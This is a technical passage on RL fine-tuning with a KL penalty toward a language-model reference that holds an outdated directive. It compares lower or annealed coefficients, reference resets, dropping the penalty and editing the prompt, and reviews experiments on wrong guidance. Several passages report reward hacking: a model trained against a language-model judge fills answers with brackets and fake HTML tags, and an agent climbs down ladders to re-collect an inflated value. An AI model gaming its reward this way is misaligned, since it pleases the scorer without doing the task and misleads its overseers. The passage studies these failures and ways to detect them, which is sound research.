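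The evidence that learning takes more samples with a poor prior is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that the number of samples required is proportional to the divergence between the optimal and language-model policies. But the sample count in their theorem depends on the length of the task, the numbers of states and actions, and ε. As stated, it does not include the divergence, so it is the same for an excellent prior and a terrible one. The theorem supports the claim that a poor prior need not prevent near-optimal performance, but not the claim that a worse prior requires more samples.

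The experiments used a simplified version, SLINVIT, which searches through actions that the language model proposes. It succeeded on 97.0% of 134 simulated household tasks, compared with 92.5% for Reflexion, a method in which the language model reviews its own failures. In one example, the model suggested taking a towel instead of a cloth, and the search corrected the mistake. These comparisons do not vary the quality of the prior, so they cannot show how the number of samples grows as guidance gets worse.

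SLINVIT also reduces the effect of a wrong prior, because it adds β times the action's probability to the estimated value, while LINVIT adds β times the log probability. The difference between 99% and 1% then contributes 0.98β instead of 4.6β. In the database example, the better route would win at any β below 0.51, provided that it was among the language model's proposals. The search considers only the model's top suggestions at each step, between two and ten in the household experiments, so lowering β cannot help if the right action is not among them.

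## Loosening the hold of the guidance during training

When β is above break-even, the engineer has to change the objective by lowering the penalty, moving the reference, or editing the directive that the reference is conditioned on. Most of these changes also make it easier for a faulty reward to override sound guidance. Figures without a named source are derived for the database example, in which L is 4.6 nats, Δ is 0.5 and the break-even β is 0.109.

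### A smaller constant coefficient

The simplest change is to use a lower, fixed β. The engineer chooses the smallest reward gap worth acting on and the odds that the right behaviour should reach, and the break-even rule then gives β. For example, it gives 0.074 for odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the new database.

By the break-even rule, reward overrides guidance when the reward gap exceeds βL, so lowering β lowers the threshold. For advice that the reference follows at odds of 99 to 1, the threshold is 0.92 at β = 0.2, 0.34 at β = 0.074 and 0.23 at β = 0.05. Lowering β also weakens the hold of advice that is still correct, because the same coefficient applies to everything the directive affects. If a scoring error gives some bad behaviour a reward advantage of 0.4, sound advice against it survives at β = 0.2 but not at β = 0.074.

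With a constant coefficient β, the loosening is at least easy to reverse. The original reference stays in the objective, so raising β moves the optimum back towards the directive.

### A coefficient that falls during training

An engineer who expects the guidance to help at first can anneal β, starting with a large value and lowering it during training. Hu and Sadigh also put instructRL's coefficient on a schedule. Annealing determines when β falls below the break-even coefficient, which does not change.

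If β falls linearly from 0.5 to zero, it passes the break-even value of 0.109 after 78% of the run. The policy takes time to respond, so in a run of 100 time units under mirror descent, the policy reaches even odds after about 86 units. Plain policy gradient would not reach even odds within the run, because it needs 108 units even without a penalty. If the new database were better by only 0.05, β would pass break-even only after 98% of the run, leaving too little time for the policy to shift.

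A strong early penalty keeps the agent from overreacting to its first few results. After the failed first query described earlier, it would try the new database again about once in 180 queries at β = 0.5, compared with once in 40,000 at β = 0.05.

Choosing a schedule means guessing how fast evidence will arrive. The 1/n rule derived earlier bases the schedule on the number of observations, whereas a schedule based on training steps lowers the penalty whether or not the agent has tried the new database.

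### Resetting the reference

A reference reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, and training continues with the same β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the effect by applying the formula for π* repeatedly. If the first round converges, the policy is

π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).

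This becomes the reference for the second round, which converges to

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β).

After k converged rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(k · r/β), which is the optimum for a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/k. The log-odds for the right behaviour are −L + kΔ/β, so recovery needs

k > βL/Δ.

| Converged rounds | New database at β = 0.5 | New database at β = 0.2 |
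|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 2 | 6.9% | **60%** |
| 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 4 | 36% | 99.6% |
| 5 | **60%** | over 99.9% |

The bold figures mark the first round in which the agent prefers the new database. The agent takes five rounds to reach that preference at β = 0.5 and two at β = 0.2.

Resetting the reference to the current policy lets evidence from the reward accumulate, which a fixed reference prevents. In Bayesian terms, each reset makes the last posterior the next prior, so the reward's evidence counts once per round rather than once in total.

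The policy, however, accumulates evidence once per round, while a Bayesian learner does so with every observation. At β = 0.2, one round contributes 2.5 nats, which a Bayesian learner would get from four or five queries. The policy is far slower because each round takes several hundred training steps. But a reset also adds weight when the agent has learned nothing new. If the estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 came from ten early queries, every round would count those ten again. Fresh samples in each round correct for lucky results, but a consistent flaw in the reward gains weight with every reset.

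This also means that with unlimited resets, any persistent reward gap eventually overrides the guidance. At β = 0.2, a spurious advantage of 0.05 would override sound advice held at 99 to 1 after 19 rounds, while the real gap of 0.5 needs two rounds to override misleading advice held at the same odds. Stopping after three or four rounds would allow the large gap to override the guidance but not the small one.

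Rounds rarely converge fully. Under mirror descent, a round of length τ adds

(Δ/β) · (1 − e^(−βτ))

nats instead of Δ/β. At β = 0.2, rounds of five time units add 1.6 nats each, and the agent crosses even odds in the third. As the rounds get shorter, the gain per unit of time approaches Δ, the same as without a penalty. The penalty is zero immediately after a reset, so an engineer who resets at every step has in effect removed the anchor.

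Resets also can't make up for missing experience. In the first round, the agent would never complete the twenty-step procedure described earlier, so the reset would copy a policy that had learned nothing about it. This would happen even at β = 0.2, where nine rounds would be enough if each converged.

The derivation assumes that the new reference gives the same probabilities as the agent. If an engineer copies the agent's weights into the reference but leaves the old directive in the reference's prompt, each reset brings back some of the directive's pull. Sharing weights, as in Penaloza and colleagues' self-distillation method, therefore doesn't count as a reset in this sense, because the reference still has the extra text in its context.

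### Why resets keep good coverage

Resets can also prevent the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues proved possible with a fixed reference. Their template for algorithms with resets is called Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. (The ARMOR paper, also by a Huang and colleagues, comes from a different group.)

If the reference stays fixed, a β small enough to allow the final improvement is too small to prevent the collapse. Resetting the reference lets the engineer keep β about as large as the range of rewards, because the gains from successive rounds add up. This strong penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that still samples the best behaviour often enough, so each round is easy.

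If the rounds converge exactly, the best behaviour can't become rarer. Each round multiplies its probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the average of that factor over all behaviours, which is never larger than the factor for the best one. In the earlier three-route example, the new database's share fell from 5% to 2.7% under plain policy gradient. One exact round at β = 0.2 instead raises it to 9.6%, and it overtakes the partial copy in the sixth round.

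Real rounds are approximate, and errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that they don't if each round ends close enough to its exact target. After T rounds, the shortfall in reward is then at most

β · ln(2C) / T,

where C is the initial coverage figure, and for most prompts every policy along the way gives the best responses at least half their initial probability. "Close enough" means a KL divergence from the target of at most 1/(64 · C · T² · ln(eT)).

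For the database agent, C is 100. The theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 at β = 0.2 after 22 rounds, each within about 8 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its target. The exact formula gives that shortfall after three rounds. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that resets prevent collapse than for estimating how many resets a run needs.

Huang and colleagues also show that a simplified version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, meets the tolerance in a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the acceptable shortfall. With a fixed reference, the number of steps can grow exponentially. In a small simulation with exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving, while REINFORCE with a fixed reference stayed on a long plateau. The full guarantees cover only policies that adjust weights on top of fixed features, with a reward that is linear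 in the same features, whereas training a real language model also changes the features.

Some algorithms reset the reference without an explicit KL term. The Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models, for example, were trained by fitting a log ratio to the reward, with the new policy's probability in the numerator and the previous policy's in the denominator. Brantley and colleagues' method fits a similar ratio but keeps the original reference in the denominator. An engineer can therefore look for a hidden anchor by checking which policy is there.

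### How resets have worked in training runs

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets offer anything that a weaker penalty does not, given that k rounds at β have the same optimum as a fixed reference at β/k. The task was summarizing Reddit posts. They had a large "gold" reward model label pairs of summaries, trained other reward models on those labels, and used those models to train the policies. This gave them two scores for every policy, the imperfect reward it was trained on and the gold score, which stood in for true quality.

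Ackermann and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuned model as the initial reference policy and, in the runs with resets, replaced it every 200 steps. They tuned β separately for the two methods, trying 0.03 to 0.1 without resets and 0.2 to 0.4 with them. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
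|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved results by 8 to 16 percentage points on three of the four models. On Pythia 1B, no constant β matched them. A schedule that lowered the coefficient to β/i in the i-th round, without changing the reference, did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

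The most informative comparison is between a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and resets at β = 0.3. Around step 1,200, where the derivation predicts that the two should match, they had similar scores on the training reward. The gold score was much higher with resets, so the two policies earned their training reward in different ways.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the effect of resetting the reference policy to the path that training takes. After each reset, the gradient spikes and the reward climbs quickly. As training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its parameters make little difference to the reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate there. The next round starts from that region and the penalty keeps the policy near it, whereas lowering β while keeping the original reference does not.

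The KL estimate may also contribute to the difference in gold score. Their code put the estimate in the loss, and *A Comedy of Estimators* found that, for GRPO, this amounts to penalising the forward KL. But k rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/k only under reverse KL. Under forward KL, two rounds at β = 0.2 would bring the database agent to 88% on the new route, compared with 80% for a single round at β = 0.1. The training rewards in the experiment were similar, so this probably explains little of the difference in gold score.

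The advantage did not carry over to every task. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets and an ordinary penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The smallest model won 17.4% of comparisons with resets and 16.9% with the penalty. The middle one won 27.1% and 27.6%, and the largest won 49.2% and 52.8%. These experiments show that resets can limit the damage from an imperfect reward model, but none used a misleading reference, so they do not test whether resets help overcome a wrong directive.

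In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours. (Other papers call this group's approach ProRL.) To keep the run going, they made a "hard reset" when validation scores fell or stopped improving, replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimizer's stored state.

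Extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop on programming problems. After a hard reset, which replaced the reference and cleared the optimizer but kept the same settings, validation scores kept rising. This suggests that the new reference helped, but clearing the optimizer could also have caused the recovery. Several later resets came with other changes, such as more responses per prompt.

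*Scaling Up RL* attributes the stagnation to a KL term that comes to dominate the loss. But the KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a reward of 1 can offset 10,000 nats. By the break-even rule, such a weak anchor would seldom determine what the optimal policy does. A sudden spike in the estimated penalty could still disrupt training, and the researchers saw the divergence jump in some runs.

*ARMOR* directly tested how often to reset the reference, using mathematics problems. Three runs, which replaced the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps, all reached higher accuracy than a run that kept it fixed. However, the method anchors the policy by adding a correct response from the reference to each group of training samples and optimising a mixture of the policy and the reference, rather than by using a KL penalty.

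Keeping only correct responses would not remove an outdated directive from such an anchor. In the database example, 97% of the prompted reference's successes would be legacy queries, because it uses them so much more often.

*ARMOR* also started runs from two checkpoints, one at peak performance and one after a decline. Both runs improved, but the one from the better checkpoint went further. The timing of a reset matters because it copies the policy as it is at that moment.

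### Training without a penalty

At β = 0 there is no break-even coefficient. Any behaviour with a higher expected reward eventually dominates, provided the agent tries it. If the agent never reads the directive, dropping the penalty removes the directive from training, along with any head start it gave. If the agent started as a copy of the prompted reference, the probability of the higher-reward behaviour still has to rise from 1%.

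Ackermann and colleagues report that some recent open models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, were trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. *Scaling Up RL* argues that removing the penalty suits base models, but that a model already fine-tuned to reason still benefits from a small penalty. In that study, the model's outputs quickly became less varied when it was trained without the penalty, and a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 slowed this.

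Whether dropping the penalty is safe depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with two kinds of reward. One used fixed rules to check the answer and its format. The other replaced the correctness check with a score from a small language model judge, which was given the correct solution. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

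| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With fixed rules, the models did at least as well without a penalty. With the judge, the larger model went from solving over a third of the problems to solving almost none, because training had taught it to please the judge. Unregularised models filled their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores. (The results for the larger model come from single runs, and the penalty was set at 0.05 without tuning.)

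Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation as another protection. It penalises the size of the gradient, which steers training away from rewards that depend on narrow quirks of a response. The method scored highest in all four settings, with 67.8% for the larger model under the judge. Because it doesn't use a reference, a wrong directive can't influence the policy through it.

Ackermann and colleagues' method is weaker against a broad error. A checker that accepts every outdated record rewards a whole class of responses equally, and nothing in the gradient would show that those responses are wrong. They acknowledge that the method could favour such "flat but incorrect" solutions, although they did not see this in their experiments.

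### Changing the directive in the reference's prompt

If the engineer knows that the directive is out of date, editing it is the most precise remedy. The reference's probabilities come from a prompt, so a new prompt changes L without retraining. After the edit, the engineer measures L again and resumes training.

| Reference's prompt | L (nats) | Break-even β | New database at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
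| Old directive | 4.6 | 0.109 | 11% |
| No directive, model prefers legacy at 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 0.228 | 57% |
| No directive, model picks legacy 40% of the time | −0.4 | none | 95% |
| "Always query the new database" | −4.6 | none | 99.9% |

The last row assumes the model follows the new directive as readily as the old one. When L is negative, the reference already favours the right route, and no positive β can reverse that preference.

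Removing the directive may not be enough, because a model that has learned from years of documentation about the legacy database could prefer it without being told to, as in the second row. Replacing the directive goes further, since the penalty then speeds up the move to the new route instead of slowing it. At β = 0.2, an agent that starts at 1% on the new route then reaches even odds in 2.5 time units under mirror descent and about 26 under policy gradient, compared with 9.2 and 108 with no penalty.

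An edit also leaves the rest of the guidance at full strength. If only some records have moved, the engineer can say which ones, and the reference policy will still favour the legacy database for the others. But the edit has to come from someone who knows what has changed.

### Scaling the penalty by confidence

An engineer who is unsure about the directive can multiply β by the probability c that it still holds. The break-even condition becomes c < Δ/(βL), or c < 54% at β = 0.2. Each directive can have its own c, so doubt about the database need not loosen the anchor on anything else.

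The Bayesian learner from the earlier comparison could supply c. It starts with 99% confidence in the outdated success rates, and results from the legacy database alone lower its confidence below 54% after about eight queries on average. After twenty, its confidence is about 0.1% and the penalty on this choice has almost disappeared, though the agent would still need to try the new route.

This scheme requires an explicit alternative to the directive, with predicted success rates that can be checked against the results. The token weighting in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* needs no such alternative, but it helps little when a blunt directive makes the reference policy confidently wrong.

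### When the reward is wrong and the directive is right

The main objection to all these remedies is that they can also help a faulty reward override a sound directive, because the break-even rule uses the recorded reward whether or not it is correct.

Suppose the directive is still correct. The legacy database really succeeds 80% of the time and the new one 30%, but a faulty checker records 30% for the legacy database and 80% for the new one. L, Δ and every optimal policy are the same as before. The table shows how often queries truly succeed in each case.

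| Option | New database | Success if the directive is outdated | Success if the checker is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep β = 0.2 | 11% | 35.5% | 74.5% |
| Halve it, for 50% confidence | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Remove the directive (40% legacy without it), β = 0.2 | 95% | 77.4% | 32.6% |
| β = 0.05, or four rounds of resets at 0.2 | 99.6% | 79.8% | 30.2% |
| No penalty | 100% | 80% | 30% |

The gains and losses in this example are equal, so loosening the anchor is worthwhile if an outdated directive is more likely than a faulty checker. If a wrong override did ten times as much harm as a missed one, the engineer would want to be at least 91% sure that the directive is outdated.

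Some of these options are also harder to undo than others. With a smaller β and the original reference, correcting the checker is enough to make the agent follow the sound directive again. After four rounds of resets, the new database has a 5.4-nat advantage in the reference, and reversing this takes three more rounds with a corrected checker unless the engineer has kept a copy of the original reference. Without a penalty, the agent has almost stopped querying the legacy database and would have to rediscover it. A mistaken edit to the directive can also have a lasting effect. If the engineer has changed the prompt to recommend the new database, the optimal agent at β = 0.2 would still use it 89% of the time after someone fixed the checker.

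The recorded rewards are identical by construction in the two cases, so no statistic computed from them alone can tell the cases apart. Bayesian confidence updated from those rewards would fall just as fast with a faulty checker, so the engineer needs evidence from another source.

**Audits.** The most direct evidence comes from people checking a few results by hand. If the checker is faulty, at most three in eight of the new database's recorded successes would be real, so the chance of finding five real ones in a row would be under 1%. Recorded failures on the legacy route are even easier to check because the agent produces so many of them, and with a faulty checker at least five in seven would turn out to be successes. A few audits can therefore show whether the checker is faulty, which thousands of training samples cannot do, provided that the people checking can recognise a correct record.

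The timing of the failures can also help show whether the directive or the reward is wrong. If legacy queries used to succeed and began to fail on the day the records moved, with no change to the checker, the directive is probably outdated. If the failures began with a new version of the checker, the reward may be at fault.

A separate test score can reveal a faulty reward during training. In the experiment with the language-model judge, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then declined. But *ARMOR* describes runs in which validation accuracy fell even though the checker was correct, because the model had come to rely on solution patterns that did not generalise. A widening gap between reward and test accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the reward is wrong.

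Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew as the model began to exploit the judge, but it also grows during a legitimate change of route. In the two-action example without a penalty, the gradient is 25 times larger when the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the new database than when it has a 1% chance, and it shrinks again as the agent settles on that database. An engineer would have to watch whether the gradient comes back down, and even a small gradient doesn't rule out a broad error in the reward.

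Reading the responses may be a better way to tell an outdated directive from an exploited scorer. When a directive is outdated, the gain in reward should come from the choice the directive gets wrong, such as which database to query. If the reward rises because of brackets, tags or other features unrelated to that choice, the policy is probably exploiting the scorer, and loosening the penalty would make the exploitation worse.

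## What experiments with wrong or degraded guidance have found

The formulas so far predict that reward overrides a wrong directive only below the break-even coefficient. Experiments in several fields bear on this prediction. Some train agents against a prompted language model, some start agents from flawed advice, and others give people false tips about a game or a gamble. The results depend heavily on how the guidance enters the learning. It can set a starting point whose influence fades with experience, add a fixed weight to each choice, or distort the values the agent learns. Calculations without a named source are derivations.

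### A reference built from a language model's answers

Hu and Sadigh designed instructRL for cooperative games in which several strategies score equally well but some are much easier for a human partner to follow. Reinforcement learning alone may settle on any of these strategies. In instructRL, a person writes an instruction, and a program combines it with a description of what the agent has just observed to prompt a language model. The model's response gives each possible action a score, and a softmax turns the scores into the reference policy's probabilities.

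The Q-learning version, instructQ, estimates the future reward Q of each action and takes the action with the highest

Q + λ · ln p,

where p is the action's probability under the prompted model. The guidance decides the choice when λL is larger than the difference in Q, which is the break-even rule with λ in place of β. Because the agent takes the maximum, its behaviour switches completely at that point. In the database example, it would always use the new database at λ = 0.1 and never at λ = 0.2, apart from random exploration.

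Hu and Sadigh first tested the method on a small game called Say-Select. Five balls are each worth +1 or −1. Alice sees the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who can't see them, then picks a ball or quits. Each ball he picks goes back on the table with a value of −1, and the game continues until he quits. Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner", and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, supplied the reference. With λ = 0.25, all ten training runs reached the intuitive strategy, in which Bob picks the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats a number. Ordinary Q-learning reached strategies that scored just as well but followed arbitrary codes.

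The instruction is wrong only when Alice repeats a number, because that ball is now worth −1 and Bob should quit. The language model was given only her latest number, so it couldn't detect the repetition, but Bob's learning algorithm was given her last two. Quitting earns 0 and picking the ball loses 1, so at λ = 0.25 the reward outweighs the reference policy if the reference favours picking by less than 4 nats, or about 55 to 1. Bob learned to quit in every run, so the reference's preference for picking was presumably weaker than that. At λ = 1, a preference of only 2.7 to 1 would have been enough to keep him picking the losing ball.

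Exploration was also easy because Bob chose at random 15% of the time, which meant he tried each of his six options at least 2.5% of the time regardless of the instruction. An agent that explores only by sampling from an anchored policy has no such minimum.

### Hanabi and a pull of one nat

The larger test used Hanabi, a card game in which two players cooperate to play cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints about colour or rank. Experienced players often agree that one kind of hint means "play this card" and the other means "save it". Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions, one to play cards after colour hints and one to play them after rank hints.

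GPT-3.5 was asked whether the agent should take each action, given the instruction and the partner's last move. An action scored 1 if "yes" was more probable than "no", and 0 otherwise. In instructQ, the softmax used these scores directly, so the reference favoured a recommended action over one that scored 0 by 1 nat, or about 2.7 to 1. The coefficient λ, which weighted the guidance, started at 0.15 and halved every 50,000 batches over 250,000 training batches. The guidance could therefore outweigh a difference in estimated value between actions of at most 0.15 points at the start and about 0.009 points in the last stage.

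The other version, instructPPO, used a KL penalty with a weight λ that fell from 0.05 to 0.01. It also doubled the scores, which made the pull 2 nats. By the break-even rule, that guidance could outweigh 0.1 points of reward at first and 0.02 at the end, provided the code did not rescale the rewards.

| Agent | Score with itself | Score with a copy from another run | Largest gap the guidance can outweigh |
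|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.77 | none |
| instructQ, colour | 23.78 | 23.77 | 0.15, falling to 0.009 |
| instructQ, rank | 23.92 | 23.78 | 0.15, falling to 0.009 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 | none |
| instructPPO, colour | 24.25 | 24.23 | 0.1, falling to 0.02 |
| instructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 | 0.1, falling to 0.02 |

Each score is an average over three runs. The instructed agents relied much more on the kind of hint their instruction named, and they scored close to the uninstructed agents. A pull of 1 nat was enough to determine which of two conventions of nearly equal value an agent used, but it could not have kept an agent on a convention that lost half a point per decision.

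Hu and Sadigh reduced the answers to 0 and 1 partly to keep the language model's own biases out of the reference. In one situation, GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a probability of 4% for playing one card and under 0.01% for playing two others, although the instruction recommended none of them. A reference proportional to those probabilities would have favoured the first card by at least 6 nats, equivalent to 0.9 points at λ = 0.15.

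Hu and Sadigh also gave the agents a helpful start by fine-tuning a policy that had already learned the rules of the game and used both kinds of hint. Neither convention was rare at the beginning, so this setup avoids the poor coverage in the database example.

Ten people then played with the agents. They averaged 9.8 points with the Q-learning agent, 7.8 with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and 18.7 with one whose instruction they had read. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points because there were so few games, but the advantage of knowing the instruction is large. The training reward couldn't reflect this benefit, because two copies of an agent coordinate well under almost any shared convention. Guidance can therefore have benefits that the reward does not measure, and a reward strong enough to override the guidance would remove those benefits too.

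### Corrupting the reference on purpose

Hu and Sadigh tested errors in the reference in two ways, first by replacing the original Hanabi instructions with simpler ones. GPT-3.5 had answered all 3,852 questions about the originals correctly, but it made 113 mistakes with the simpler colour instruction and 110 with the simpler rank instruction, about 3% in each case. With the colour instruction, 109 of the 113 mistakes came after a rank hint, where the model sometimes advised playing a card when it should not have.

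When agents trained on the simple instructions were paired with agents trained on the originals, scores fell from 23.80 to 23.75 for colour and from 23.77 to 23.71 for rank. However, a false "yes" is a mild error in this system because it raises a wrong action to the same score as the recommended ones. L between them is then zero, so any difference in reward can decide the choice.

In the second test, they flipped a random share of the 0s and 1s in the reference and retrained. Flipping 10–15% of the entries did not noticeably change how well the new agents played with uncorrupted ones. Beyond that, scores fell, and more quickly for the rank instruction than for the colour one.

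Most of these flips don't create misleading guidance either. The reference favours a particular wrong action over a particular recommended one only if both entries flip. With 15% noise, this happens to 2.25% of such pairs. Another 25.5% become ties, and the remaining 72% keep the original preference. The errors from random flips also vary from one situation to another, whereas an outdated directive causes the same error everywhere it applies.

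An agent could also score badly on this test while playing excellently with copies of itself, because playing well with an uncorrupted agent requires following the same convention. The two conventions were about equally good, so the reward gave agents little incentive to abandon a corrupted instruction for the original one. The results show that agents can tolerate scattered errors in a weak reference, but they don't show that reward can overcome a strong reference that is consistently wrong.

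### Flawed advice as a starting point

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write if-then rules to guide an agent in a grid world. In the main task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room. It receives a reward only for finishing. The rules covered eight sub-skills, and Kadkol and Wong damaged the guidance by replacing one or two of these sub-skills with random actions.

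The agent was trained without a KL penalty. The advice shaped its initial value estimates and guided some of its exploration. At the start of training, the agent followed the rules for 25% of its actions, acted randomly for another 25%, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. The rule-following and random shares fell to 2.5% each during training. The influence of the advice therefore faded regardless of how wrong it was, and the agent's behavior came to depend mostly on experience.

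Kadkol and Wong compared two ways of using the rules before training. In the first, the agent learned action values from successful demonstrations, which led it to copy the demonstrated actions. In the second, called value warm-starting, the agent learned which situations tend to lead to reward and gave every action in a situation the same initial value. For example, every action near the unlocked door started with the same high value.

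| Sub-skill replaced with random actions | Return from the rules alone | Agent with value warm-starting |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar only near the end of training |

The returns are averages over five runs. An agent without advice stayed near zero throughout. When two sub-skills were random, most agents still reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest agent, which had random sub-skills for walking to the door and searching for the box, levelled off at a return of around 0.6.

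The agents that copied actions did worse. Their returns started high, dropped to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps, and recovered to only about 0.4–0.7 by 2 million steps when one sub-skill was random. According to Kadkol and Wong, further training overwrote the copied behaviour before the agents learned to compensate for the missing skill.

Agents with nearly intact advice also went through this drop, so it may not come only from unlearning bad advice. Those with random key pickup or door opening started highest and took longest to decline, although their rules alone earned 0.88. The two methods also differed in more than what they copied, because value warm-starting learned from failed as well as successful episodes and calculated its targets from complete episodes. The comparison supports starting without action preferences when advice is unreliable, but it doesn't show how much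 of the benefit comes from that choice.

Random advice is also easier to overcome than misleading advice. A random sub-skill favours no action, so L is zero. An agent that acts randomly will sometimes pick up the key by chance, and would do so much more often than one told to leave it alone. These experiments therefore measure how much experience an agent needs to make up for missing help, not how much it needs to overcome misleading advice.

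In an appendix, Kadkol and Wong come closer to testing a wrong directive. They wrote three rule sets by hand, the worst of which could put steps in the wrong order, such as trying the door before fetching the key. On two simpler tasks, agents that started from the worst rules reached about the same return as the others within a million steps. On the key, door and box task, agents with the worst rules earned almost no return for the first half-million steps and levelled off near 0.1, while agents with better rules started at 0.3–0.4 and kept improving. Because the warm start kept only successful demonstrations, bad rules probably also left the agent with fewer useful examples, a problem that wrong guidance can cause even without a penalty keeping the agent close to that guidance.

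### Advice that changes the learned values

Guidance can do more lasting damage if the agent treats it as part of an action's value. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) studied agents that describe a game in terms of objects and relations, such as being on a ladder. In a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo without enemies, the agent had to climb to the top. The experimenters gave it advice that seemed harmless, to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and raised its estimate of the value of going up. The agent began climbing down ladders so that it could climb them again and collect the inflated value.

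The experimenters checked the trained agents against rules that a language model, GPT-5, had judged essential for the game. The agents trained without advice, with advice alone, and with extra intermediate rewards alone each satisfied all three rules. The agent trained with both advice and intermediate rewards satisfied two. When the experimenters added a monkey as a threat, all four agents satisfied one of four rules. These counts are too small to show how often advice does harm, and they fit poorly with the claim that the advice alone badly disrupted learning. The ladder loop is more informative because it shows how the harm arises.

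The same paper gives a formula for combining advice with experience. When the agent takes an advised action, the algorithm updates the action's value from the reward, then raises it if necessary so that it exceeds the value of every other action by a small margin. Golivand and colleagues describe the advice as a soft constraint because the agent follows it only with a certain probability, which can decline over time. But the adjusted values go into the training data, so an advised action's recorded value is higher than those of the alternatives however poorly it performs, and the preference can persist after the agent stops consulting the advice.

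A KL penalty does not create the ladder loop, because its average in any situation is at least zero. An agent that follows the guidance avoids the penalty but never receives a bonus it could return to collect. When the penalty is above break-even, the agent can value both databases accurately and still mostly choose the worse one. Removing the directive then corrects the optimum immediately, but an agent trained on inflated values would first have to unlearn them.

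### A false warning that prevents its own correction

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, compared people with a Bayesian learner on ten simple video games. Players had to discover the rules, and some received a message from an earlier player. The Bayesian learner treated the message as evidence about the rules. For each possible set of rules, it multiplied the prior probability by the probability of the observed events under those rules and by the probability that someone who believed those rules would write the message.

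Messages from human players helped overall, although 11% of them contained errors. With the messages, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the artificial learner. In one game, however, a message warned that harmless green blocks were dangerous. The person who received the warning and the artificial learner both touched none of the green blocks for three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average.

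The message counts only once in the learner's formula, while evidence from play accumulates, so experience should eventually correct a false message. But the learner gets that evidence by touching a green block, which a false warning keeps it from doing. The same problem slows the Thompson sampler described earlier. The learner tends to discover a false claim that something is good, because it tries the thing and fails.

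The artificial learner may also fail to test the warning because it keeps only 20 candidate sets of rules and explores where they disagree. If the learner should give the harmless explanation a probability of 5%, a random sample of 20 candidates would omit it 36% of the time. All the candidates would then agree that green is dangerous, and the learner would have no reason to test the warning. The algorithm keeps proposing changes to its candidates, so it can later bring the right explanation back.

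This evidence comes from a single false message, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how long such warnings usually last. Colas and colleagues found a related effect with advice that was true but incomplete. They ran chains of ten artificial players, each of which had two lives and then wrote a message for the next. One game had two workable strategies, and a message could describe only one of them. Later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. Colas and colleagues attribute this partly to messages steering players away from the other strategy.

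### How people respond to false instructions

Psychologists have studied the same conflict in people for longer. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) examined how instructions affect trial-and-error learning, building on evidence that people follow instructions even when the results are poor. In their task, which later researchers also used, people choose between symbols that are rewarded with different probabilities. Those falsely told that one symbol is good keep choosing it more often than symbols that are rewarded equally often.

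Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version with six symbols in three fixed pairs. They told participants that one symbol had "the best chance of being correct", although it was the worse of its pair. Training lasted 240 trials, 80 of them with the misdescribed pair. The analysis excluded people who had not learned the other pairs or had missed too many trials, leaving 103, so a general inability to learn can't explain why participants stayed with the false instruction.

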